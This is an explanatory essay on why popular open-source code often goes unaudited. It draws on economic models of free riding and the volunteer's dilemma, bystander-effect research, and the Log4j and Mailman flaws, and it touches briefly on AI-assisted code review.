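# Why widely shared code and AI models can go unaudited: free riding and the belief that someone else has checked

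## What it means for shared code to be unexamined

Open-source software has source code, the text that programmers write, that anyone may read, use, change and pass on, usually free of charge. A developer makes a program open source by putting its code on a public site with a licence that grants these permissions. The code is then technically out of the developer's control, as the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma pointed out in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023). Otherwise unrelated products contain the same free components, so a fault in one component can affect every product that uses it. After Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, came to light in 2014, people publicly questioned whether anybody had looked for such faults.

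Much open source code is in libraries, also called packages, which each do one job and can be used by other programs. Sharma gives the example of a company building a rival to Microsoft Word that needs a button to right-justify text. Its programmers can write that code themselves, or they can copy in a free project that already does the job and spend their time on something customers will pay for. A package used this way is a dependency of the program. The package's own dependencies come along with it, and programmers call these transitive dependencies.

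Software can depend on long chains of shared code. For its 2026 report, Black Duck, a company that sells tools for checking software, examined 947 commercial codebases (a codebase is the source code of one product) and found open source in 98% of them, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports an average of well over a thousand components per codebase, many of which no developer had explicitly chosen. Black Duck has an interest in worrying its customers, though a count of components is hard to slant, and its sample may not represent all software.

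Log4j, a free Java library for logging (keeping a running record of what a program does), shows how widely one library can spread. Developers built it into thousands of other packages, which other developers built into products. When a serious flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021, security staff around the world had to deal with hundreds of millions of devices that might contain it, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* puts the number of affected Java packages above 35,000, more than 8% of the main public repository for them. The Log4j team had no list of its users, which the Board notes is normal for open source.

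A maintainer decides what goes into a component and keeps it working by reading proposed changes, answering bug reports and writing fixes. Many maintainers are volunteers. Sharma wrote in *Open-Source Security* (2022) that about 30% of open-source projects, including some very popular ones, have a single maintainer. Tim Mackey of Black Duck told Help Net Security that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of projects. By his account, companies that use the code do not make up the shortfall, because their development teams choose a dependency once and then neither watch for updates nor invest in it. Shared infrastructure is any component that many independent systems rely on and no single user controls. In software, most of it has many users and only a handful of maintainers.

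### Five things people mean by "examined"

Someone who calls a component well examined may mean any of five things, none of which guarantees the next: many people use it, anyone can read its source, somebody read each change before it was merged, somebody audited it, or somebody audited it together with the software around it.

Ordinary use reveals some faults, because people notice and complain when a library crashes or returns wrong answers. But a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone sends the program an input that no honest user would send, so years of use without complaints are weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

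Publishing source code lets people read it but doesn't ensure that anyone does. The saying that enough eyeballs make every bug shallow assumes that people are reading the code. Sharma thinks open code is often more secure than closed code, but adds that this advantage depends on enough people looking. The public source is also not always the code that people install. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, compared the packages that users download with the projects' public source repositories. In 20.1% of the updates they analysed, the download contained at least one file that was missing from the repository. This can happen for innocent reasons, such as a tool generating files automatically, but a person who had read the whole repository would still not have read those files.

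In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it goes in. Even the most popular packages are often only partly reviewed. Imtiaz and Williams studied the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public registries, for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and looked at each package's ten latest updates. They traced the changed lines to the recorded edits that introduced them, then searched GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, for signs that a second person had reviewed those edits. Only 9.0% of the packages had full review for every update in the sample. About half of the updates (52.5%) had only some of their changes reviewed. The search would have missed any review that left no mark on GitHub, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

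An audit is a deliberate search for faults in a component as it stands. A reviewer instead looks at the difference between the old version and the new one, and mostly trusts the old one. Imtiaz and Williams likewise assume in their measurements that the user already trusts the current version. If nobody has ever audited that version, its faults can remain even if every later change is reviewed perfectly.

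The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, awards badges to projects for good practice. Its gold-level criteria, listed on the application site *BadgeApp*, treat review and audit as separate requirements. People other than the author must review at least half of all proposed changes to judge whether each is worthwhile and free of known issues. The project must also have had a security review within the past five years, in which people as well as tools look for problems, particularly design problems that tools cannot detect. But a project's own members may carry out the security review, as the BadgeApp team did for its own software. OpenSSF also warns that no set of practices can guarantee software without defects.

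An audit of the whole system covers how components work together, including faults that none of them has alone. Two libraries can each work as documented and still be dangerous together if one passes along text from strangers and the other acts on any text it receives.

### A feature that passed review

That is roughly what went wrong in Log4j. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community asked the project to support lookups through JNDI and supplied the code. JNDI is a standard Java interface that lets a program fetch data and objects by name from a directory server. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on July 18. With the new feature, Log4j scanned the messages it was recording for a special pattern, fetched whatever the pattern pointed to, and put the result into the message.

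Log messages often contain text from outsiders, such as a user name typed into a login page. An attacker could type the pattern instead of a name, point it at their own server, and make the program load and run code from that server. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021, more than eight years after the feature was added. US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10 out of 10.

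Log4j was in use almost everywhere, its source was public, and its team had read the change, but it lacked an audit of the feature or of the combination with JNDI. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications could have identified the flaw, and that the volunteers who led the project in 2013 did not have the resources for one. JNDI is designed to fetch things by name, and Log4j to record what a program receives. The danger came from connecting them without properly checking the requests. The Board's finding about resources covers only 2013. Someone may have searched the library in later years and missed the flaw, which would be a different kind of failure.

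### Free riders and bystanders

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not diminish it and nobody can shut anyone else out of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. An audit is a public good when its findings go into the next free release, but a private one when a company repairs only its own copy and tells nobody. Sharma considers open-source code itself a less pure public good. Copying it uses nothing up, but more users make more demands on the limited time of the people who support it.

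Free riding is benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that together create the temptation: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. If everyone holds back, there is still a free rider problem, but the good is never produced and nobody can free ride on it. For example, users of a library that nobody has audited free ride on the maintainers' programming, but there is no audit for them to free ride on.

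In psychology, the bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to act when others who could act are present. One proposed cause is diffusion of responsibility. *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* gives the traditional explanation that each additional bystander takes a share of the responsibility to help, so each person's share shrinks. Researchers have also proposed other causes, such as fear of embarrassment. The effect also varies. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of others mattered less when people saw the situation as dangerous.

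Free riders and bystanders both leave shared code unread, but for different reasons. A free rider knows that the code hasn't been checked and leaves the work to others because the benefit to them would not justify the effort. A bystander may mistakenly think their help isn't needed. In *Factors influencing the performance of cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers*, a 2025 interview study, one participant recalled seeing many people around and said, "I thought it wouldn't be necessary for me to go." The software equivalent is the bystander assumption, the belief that someone must already have checked code that so many people use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes collective action problems, in which conflicting interests prevent an outcome that everyone would prefer, from coordination problems, in which a lack of information prevents it.

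Free riding and diffusion of responsibility can be hard to tell apart, because diffusion of responsibility does not require a false belief. A programmer may know that nobody has audited a library and still feel little duty to do it, because a million other people use it too. To an observer, that programmer looks just like a free rider, so writers understandably confuse the two ideas. In a 2022 article, Sharma observes that companies can profit from open source without spending anything to improve it, then writes, "Psychologists call this the bystander effect." That behavior is free riding, but her next sentence, which says that each party feels less responsible when many could act, does describe the bystander effect.

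### What would tell the explanations apart

The confusion matters because the remedies differ. If free riding is the problem, people should respond to money and private stakes. The encyclopedia entry *Free Riders* describes individual incentives, which reward those who contribute or penalize those who do not. Sharma's proposal to hold software vendors liable for flaws in the open-source code they ship would be such a penalty. Announcing that nobody has audited a library should have little effect, since free riders already know that.

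Bystanders should respond to being told what was checked, by whom and when, because a user who wrongly believes that an audit exists has no reason to pay for one, however cheap, until somebody corrects the belief. They should also behave differently once the duty to audit belongs to a particular person instead of seeming to belong to everybody. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* suggests that diffusion of responsibility could similarly explain the silence that often follows an e-mail request to many people.

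Real interventions seldom separate these predictions. A company that hires an auditor for a library both supplies money and names a responsible person, so a good result fits both accounts. Better tests are cases where money arrives without a clear assignment of duty, or where users learn what nobody has checked and no money changes hands. What people say about their sense of duty is a poor substitute for such cases. The Spanish study *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024) compared 806 people who imagined being the only witness to an assault with 752 who imagined other witnesses present. The second group rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower (5.14 against 5.45), but the groups did not differ reliably in how ready they were to help the victim or call the police.

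People may also have looked and missed the fault because it was hard to see. In that case neither free riding nor a bystander's complacency explains the miss, and paying for more reading, or assigning someone to do it, would help only if it brought in a new skill or method. Log4j gives this explanation some support. The team did read the change, and the Board's conclusion depended on a reviewer with particular experience, which more readers of the same kind would not have supplied. The Board was also judging with hindsight, and a flaw looks easier to find once everyone knows which feature contains it.

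Difficulty can also worsen the economic problem, because the harder a fault is to find, the more an audit costs and the more tempting it is to leave the audit to somebody else. So when a fault has survived for years in popular code, it helps to know whether a competent person ever searched the part that contained it. A documented search that missed the fault suggests it was hard to find. If nobody searched, the next question is whether the users knew that.

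## Why each user leaves the audit to others

Anyone who audits a free library does all the work and receives only a small part of the benefit. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian worked out how much effort to expect from people in that position. The people in his model know how burdensome effort is, what it achieves and how much the others will do, so if they audit too little, only their incentives can explain it.

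### What an audit is worth to one user

Each user, numbered i, chooses an amount of effort, xᵢ. A unit of effort costs that user cᵢ, and the user gains vᵢ if the system works. The efforts combine into a figure F, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. User i can therefore expect a payoff of

P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ

More effort always makes the system more reliable, but each further unit helps less than the one before.

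Varian considers three ways for efforts to combine, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer had compared in 1983. Under total effort, the outcome depends on the sum of everybody's efforts. Under best shot it depends on the largest single effort, and under weakest link on the smallest. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate these rules with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, everybody's efforts add up. If champions settle the dispute by single combat, only the best knight's effort counts. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it.

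When people write code together, security depends on the least careful programmer, since one careless programmer can let in a flaw that exposes every user. Anderson and Moore treat testing for flaws as depending on everyone's combined effort. Auditing can also depend on the best single effort, though. If two auditors read the same code in the same way, they mostly find the same things, and only the more thorough one's work matters. They add to each other's work when they read different parts of a library or use different methods.

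Under total effort, a user goes on auditing for as long as another unit of effort is worth more to them than it costs. They stop when

vᵢ·P′(F) = cᵢ

where P′(F) is the amount by which one more unit would raise the probability that the system works. This equation fixes the total amount of auditing that would satisfy user i, no matter who does it. Suppose that seven units would satisfy Ann and two would satisfy Bob. Bob knows that Ann won't stop short of seven, so he does nothing and Ann does all seven herself. In general, the only user who does any work is the one with the highest ratio of value to cost, v/c, and everyone else free rides. (Users who tie for the highest ratio may split the work in any way.) Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

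Seven units is still too few, because Ann weighs the cost only against her own benefit, and Bob benefits too. For the group as a whole, the work should continue until the value of one more unit to *all* users has fallen to its cost. Whoever can do the work most cheaply should do it, and that may not be Ann. For example, a bank that relies heavily on an encryption library might end up auditing it even though a specialist firm with less at stake could do so for half the price.

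Ann's decision doesn't depend on how many other people use the library. If a thousand more people like her install it, the equilibrium amount of auditing stays the same, but the amount that would be best for everyone grows because a flaw could harm each new user too. A popular library therefore falls further short of the best amount than an obscure one does. When auditing takes some users less effort than others, Varian finds that extra users help, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can audit with little effort.

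In the weakest-link case, where security depends on the least careful programmer, adding programmers can do harm if they differ. Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful programmer, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost (v/c) sets the standard, and each newcomer may lower it. If the programmers are all alike, they can settle on the level of care that is best for the group, however many of them there are. Anderson and Moore concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. A typical free library already has few programmers and many users, but those users serve as testers only if they actually test it.

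### A thousand users and one library

Suppose a thousand identical users share a library, and a unit of auditing costs any of them 1. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. The chance of failure is then e^(−x), so each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure.

Suppose a thousand users share a library that fails with probability e^(−x) after x units of auditing. Each unit costs 1, and each user values a working library at 10. A little more auditing is then worth 10·e^(−x) per unit to any one user, which falls to the cost of 1 when x reaches ln 10, or about 2.3 units. Users stop auditing there, and the library fails with a probability of 10%. To all thousand users together, a little more auditing is worth 10,000·e^(−x) per unit, so they would gain by continuing to ln 10,000, or about 9.2 units, where the probability of failure is 0.01%.

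The missing 6.9 units of auditing would cost 6.9 and save the thousand users about 999 in total. If the users split the bill equally, each would pay less than 0.01, but a user who paid it alone would spend 6.9 to save about 1.

If each user values the library at only 0.5, the first unit of auditing would cost any one of them more than it is worth to them, so nobody audits. As a group, they would still be best off with ln 500, or about 6.2, units.

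The formula assumes that an unaudited library is certain to fail, but plenty of unaudited code works for years. Suppose instead that the library has only a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that auditing reduces this chance along the same curve. A user who values reliability at 10 now behaves like the user who valued it at 0.5, because 5% of 10 is 0.5. Lowering a user's estimate of the risk therefore has the same effect on the decision as lowering the money at stake. If users put the risk at 5% only because they assume that someone has already checked, they will refuse to pay for an audit on ordinary economic grounds, but the bystander assumption will have caused the refusal.

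Best shot can produce a worse result than total effort, although Varian treats the two as equivalent. Suppose one user values reliability at 10 and another values it at 20. Under total effort, the second user does all the auditing, about 3.0 units, and the library works 95% of the time. Under best shot, the first user may do 2.3 units, which makes the library work 90% of the time. The second user cannot add to that audit and would have to do all 3.0 units themselves to reach 95%. A new audit would be worth 16 to them after subtracting their effort, while the existing one is worth 18, so they rely on the existing one.

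### One very large user

If a single company that values the library at 1,000 joins the thousand users who value it at 0.5, the company audits until 1,000·e^(−x) equals 1, which takes about 6.9 units.

| Users | Auditing in equilibrium | Chance of failure | Best amount for everyone | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who value reliability at 10 | 2.3 | 10% | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 who value it at 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 6.2 | 0.2% |
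| The same, plus one company at 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 7.3 | 0.07% |

One big user will do almost as much auditing as would be best for all users, and the others benefit for free. Popular libraries have such users. Sharma names Apple, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft among the companies that were heavily attacked after the Log4j flaw became public. Varian's model predicts that companies like these will audit too little, but not that they will leave an important library entirely unaudited. If they do leave one unaudited, free riding cannot be the whole explanation.

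The company's v might be smaller than it looks, because v counts only the company's own losses. Anderson and Moore cite Varian's remark from 2000 that a consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking somebody else's website. If a flaw would mainly hurt a company's customers, the company has less reason to look for it, unless it is legally liable for their losses. A company may also be able to protect itself more cheaply than by auditing, for instance by isolating the library from its important data.

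Large users might also wait for one another. Varian works out what happens when one user moves first and the others can see what it did. Sometimes the user with more at stake can leave the job to one with less. In the example of the users at 10 and 20, the user at 20 again gets 18 by leaving the work to the other and 16 by doing it. This works only between users with similar stakes. A company with 1,000 at stake would get 900 by leaving the work to a user at 10, and 992 by doing it itself. Two rival cloud companies might therefore wait for each other, but a giant would not wait for a crowd of small users. Even when one user leaves the work to another, somebody still does an audit.

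The most plausible explanation for a complete lack of audits is what the company believes about the risk. Suppose it uses a thousand open-source components and thinks each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a disastrous flaw. Its stake in auditing each component then falls from 1,000 to 1, and an audit is no longer worthwhile. The company would audit none of them, even though by its own estimate it should expect about one disastrous flaw among them. This is rational if the company cannot tell which component to worry about, but it is a mistake if the one-in-a-thousand estimate comes from assuming that others have checked.

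### When one volunteer is enough

Users in Varian's model choose how much auditing to do. Sometimes, though, the choice is yes or no, such as whether to pay a firm for an audit. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of choice in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

Each of n players receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. A player who acts therefore gets b − c, while one who waits gets b if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise. It would be best for exactly one player to act, no matter which, but players who cannot talk to each other don't know which of them should. Theorists therefore usually assume that every player acts with the same probability, p.

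Players will leave the decision to chance like this only if acting and waiting pay equally well. Acting pays b − c for certain. Waiting pays b unless the other n − 1 players all wait too, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(n−1). So

b − c = b·[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. The probability that all n players wait is (1 − p)^n, and this works out as

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

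As the number of players, n, grows, the exponent falls towards 1, and the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b. If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit to each player, that limit is 10%.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 2.3 | 10% |

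A player alone would always act, because b is larger than c. With more players, there is a risk that nobody will. This risk grows with the size of the group but soon levels off. Each player becomes less likely to act, but the larger number of players partly makes up for this. The risk rises by almost seven percentage points between two players and ten, and by little more than two between ten and a million.

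The cost of an audit affects whether anyone does it far more than the number of users does. If an audit costs half of what it is worth to each user, a large group will leave it undone about half the time. If it costs more than it is worth to any of them, there is no dilemma and nobody does it. Standard theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect a library with a million users to go unaudited more often than one with a hundred.

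### What people did in experiments

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested the theory on 648 people in laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each person decided once whether to volunteer, without knowing what the others had chosen. If at least one member of a group volunteered, everyone in it earned €10, but each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the formula predicts.

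| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Theory | Volunteered at €8 | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The theory predicted volunteering well in groups of three when it cost €5, but badly in almost every other case. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and raising the cost to €8 clearly reduced it only in groups of three. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whereas the theory gave a group of 100 an even chance of having one at €5 and a one-in-five chance at €8. Groups of three were the least likely to have a volunteer, with 67% having one at €5 and 41% at €8.

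Every large group had at least one volunteer, but there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. Still, if a fifth of people volunteer, a group of a hundred is almost certain to include a volunteer. People who held back mostly said they had expected others to volunteer, which was a safe assumption in the larger groups.

The other experiment took place in a real job market. For *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020) hired almost 2,800 people through a German website for small online jobs, without telling them they were in a study. Each worker received €0.90 for rating internet forum comments for hate speech. The researchers then told the workers that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments, which took most people between 8 and 16 minutes. If anyone volunteered, every team member would receive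 a further €0.90. Teams had about 3, 30 or 300 members.

About 54% of workers volunteered to continue, whatever the size of their team. When a worker's bonus depended only on their own work, 68% agreed to continue, and with no bonus, 27% did. So workers did free ride, but no more in teams of 300 than in teams of three. In a team of 300, about 160 people offered to do a job that needed one. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people may be of fixed types: some will do the work for nothing, some do it when asked, and some take any chance to avoid it. They call this speculation and did not design the study to test it.

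Both experiments contradict the prediction that larger groups are more likely to leave the job undone. They also show why a finding about individuals can mislead us about groups. The bystander effect, which Darley and Latané found in staged emergencies in the 1960s, makes each person less likely to help as the group grows, but the chance that at least one person helps may still rise.

Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, tries to repair the theory by supposing that some people always volunteer because they assume nobody else will, and that everyone else takes these people into account. If a fifth of people are like this, a group of five should contain one, who will do the job.

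In another case of Guha's model, the calculating players believe that a fifth of people are worst-case planners, but only a tenth are. Nobody then acts in 40% of groups of six, compared with about 6% in the standard theory, because too many players rely on worst-case planners who aren't there. Guha's arithmetic is rough, since it treats a tenth of ten people as exactly one person, when a random group of ten would have no worst-case planners about a third of the time. The case still shows that overestimating other people's diligence can do more damage than free riding alone. Users who wrongly think that experts are reading a library's code are in much the same position.

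Volunteers are harder to find for shared code than they were in the experiments. The participants had received a direct request, knew that nobody had done the job yet, and could all do it. Volunteering also left them better off than if nobody had acted. The typical user of a library has received no request to audit it and lacks the skills to do so. For users who could, the work may take weeks. Even a library with many users may therefore have almost none for whom an audit is both possible and worthwhile.

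Even a willing group may act late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, the investor waited until the last moments. Software audits have no such deadline to make someone act, and an attacker may find a flaw while everyone waits.

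### Why features get written anyway

If free riding were the whole story, nobody would write free software in the first place. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, explains why people may even write too much of it. He adds two things to the textbook model. Contributors gain something for themselves, such as status or a chance to show off their ability, and users bear costs, such as the time it takes to learn the software. A contributor's payoff is

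B(X) − C(X) + σ·b − c(x)

Here X is the total of all contributions, B(X) is the benefit of using the result, and C(X) is the trouble of using it. The effort of the contributor's own work is c(x). The contributor's personal reward is b, and σ is its strength. The reward can depend on how much the contributor adds or on their share of the total.

When σ is zero, people contribute too little, as usual. If the software is costless to use, a personal reward makes people contribute too much only when it is strong and depends on each person's share. Contributors then try to outdo one another but end up with equal shares, so the extra work doesn't increase anyone's share, though free riders benefit from it.

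The result is worse for users when the software also takes effort to learn. Either kind of reward, if strong enough, then produces more features than users want, and in a very large population even a weak reward is enough. Sacks contrasts this with Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and offers the proverb "too many cooks spoil the broth" instead. He cites a study of open-source programs in which users were less satisfied with larger components. That fits the model, but users may also have been less satisfied because larger components do harder jobs.

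Sacks's model has only one kind of contribution, with no separate place for review or auditing. We can extend it with an inference that Sacks does not make. Everyone can see who wrote a new feature, while a careful audit that finds nothing leaves little to show for it. If status follows visible work, programmers who seek status should write plenty of features and do few audits, and each new feature adds to the code that needs auditing.

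Evidence on code review supports only part of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Reviewers looked at about 80% of the proposed changes people had made without AI, the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents that write code were in use. This does not suggest neglect, but human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line. Better code or help from automated reviewers could also explain the drop.

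The behaviour of senior programmers goes against the inference. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied open-source projects before and after the launch of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Compared with other contributors, core members submitted less code of their own after the launch and reviewed slightly more of other people's. (The paper reports a 42.9% fall in code submissions, but its estimate of −0.357 on a logarithmic scale works out at about 30%.) People with an established place in a project seem to take on reviewing when the work piles up, even if it brings them less recognition.

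None of this evidence measures audits, so the claim that status draws people away from auditing remains untested. Finding a serious flaw can also raise someone's status. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, list professional reputation among the rewards for researchers who report flaws. Auditors may therefore gain status only when they find a flaw, although users would also benefit from knowing about searches that find nothing.

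### Attention runs out, and findings can stay secret

Open source is an impure public good because its maintainers have limited time. Sharma compares the code to *Moby Dick*, which publishers can reprint forever without harming anyone's copy, and maintenance to the printing house, which has limited staff and presses. A company whose product became very popular could raise the price and hire people, but a free project can't fund new staff this way because it doesn't charge its users.

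Extra users can reduce the amount of auditing if they take up the time of the few people who know the code well, because this raises the cost of auditing for the people best placed to do it. Varian's model leaves out this effect, since extra users there do not affect anyone's costs and so do not reduce auditing. In the example with a thousand users who value reliability at 10, raising the cost of auditing from 1 to 2 cuts the auditing from 2.3 units to 1.6 and doubles the chance of failure to 20%.

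More searching for flaws can worsen the shortage of reviewers' attention. The free data-transfer program cURL used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws, which attracted more reports for its maintainers to read. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), the project ended the bounty in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-generated reports took up much of the maintainers' time and produced few useful findings. Paid staff have similar trouble. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational company said that AI-assisted programming had made reviewing harder, partly because proposed changes had become larger and more numerous. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up.

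An audit is a public good only if the auditor shares the findings. A programmer who wants others to use a new feature has to publish it, but someone who finds a flaw can keep it secret and may sell the information or use it to break into other people's systems. Secrecy makes searching more profitable because the finder doesn't share the benefit with everybody. Anderson and Moore describe two firms, iDefense and Tipping Point, that bought information about flaws and gave it to their paying customers and the software's maker at the same time, so customers could protect themselves before anyone else. This gets around free riding, but it also gives the seller a reason to want non-customers to suffer, and Anderson and Moore warn that such a firm might gain by leaking what it knows.

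Criminals have the strongest reason to search for flaws in secret. Park and Park model a contest between well-meaning hackers, who report the flaws they find, and malicious ones, who exploit or sell them and usually earn far more. Each hacker chooses whether to examine an open system or a closed one, which takes more effort to examine. The extra effort deters well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones, who expect to earn more. When there are enough hackers, malicious ones are therefore more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones.

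That is a good argument for publishing source code, but the model assumes that at least some of the well-meaning hackers can examine an open system without effort. Park and Park acknowledge that their proof does not carry over directly if the examination takes everyone even a little effort, though they believe that open systems would still be safer in practice. When a library is so large that an expert needs weeks to read it, examining it takes everyone effort, and a well-meaning hacker has the same reason as any other user to leave the work to somebody else.

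## The belief that popular code has already been checked

The best-known argument for trusting popular open-source code comes from the programmer Eric Raymond: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. People often take it to mean that code is safe once enough people can read it. Raymond's fuller version, in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, claims only that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

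The people Raymond had in mind were already working on the program. Torvalds sometimes released a new version of Linux's core more than once a day, and his users installed it, ran into problems and reported them. Raymond describes the contributors as people who cared enough to use the software, learned how it worked, looked for solutions to its problems and came up with plausible fixes. Someone who installs a library and never opens its source code has only used the software. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

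A post on Microsoft's security blog points out that Raymond's rule doesn't mention reading code. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a blog post written soon after Heartbleed became public, argues that what matters for security is "that people really look," with analysis tools as well as their eyes, and that most programmers have never learned to write secure code.

Raymond's evidence for his law was that Linux worked. If the law were false, he argued, a system that complex should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But a system can run for years with flaws that cause no trouble until someone exploits them. When such a flaw is found, defenders of the law can always reply that too few people were looking. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer?* calls this circular, since the only evidence that too few people were looking is that they missed the bug.

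### Do users really believe it?

John Viega wrote Mailman, a free program for running e-mail lists. In Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, he recalls that Mailman had glaring security holes for three years, until March 2000. People installed it thousands of times and nobody reported the holes, although anyone with a basic text-search tool and a little knowledge of security could have found them in seconds. Viega concluded that everyone using Mailman had "assumed that someone else had done the proper security auditing."

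Viega inferred this from the lack of reports, and some users may never have thought about security at all. Still, free riding alone is a weak explanation when a check takes seconds, though users couldn't have known beforehand how quick it would be. Viega also noticed that programmers mostly read the part of a program they want to change, and that they are thinking about the new feature as they read. A program can therefore have many readers without any of them looking for security flaws.

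In *Why Do Developers Use Trivial Packages?*, Abdalkareem, Nourry and colleagues (2017) studied tiny packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Each had no more than 35 lines of code, and one only tests whether a number is positive. The 88 developers who answered the survey most often said they used such packages because they thought them well implemented and tested. But only 45.2% of the packages had any tests, and the developers could have found this out in a minute or two.

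The survey had a response rate of about 8%, and testing a package is not the same as auditing it. The developers were partly right, because Abdalkareem and colleagues found that the packages appeared to be "deployment tested," meaning that people had tested them by using them.

Developers don't simply follow popularity figures, though. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment that artificially raised some packages' stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, and other packages' download counts on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Neither change had a detectable effect on later downloads. Many developers know that stars can be bought, so they may ignore the numbers and still assume that someone has checked a well-known library.

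### What bystanders do

Psychologists began to study a similar assumption after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people watched the attack and none called the police, though later researchers have questioned this account. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suggested that witnesses who cannot see what the others are doing may tell themselves that "somebody else must be doing something."

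To test this, they had each student sit alone in a room and discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, asked for help and then choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask whether anyone else was helping. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure. The main comparison involved 52 women.

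| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 4 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of n people independently has a chance P of helping, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. A student who believed four others were listening was far less likely to act than one who believed no one else was, but five such students together would have given the victim about the same chance of help as a lone student. But the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had acted, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was zero.

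Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students also said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the results contradict this. Developers may similarly misjudge why they never audited a library.

The experiment tested only 13 students at the largest group size and 13 at the smallest, but later research confirms the main result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The effect may be weaker in dangerous emergencies because people recognise these faster and more clearly.

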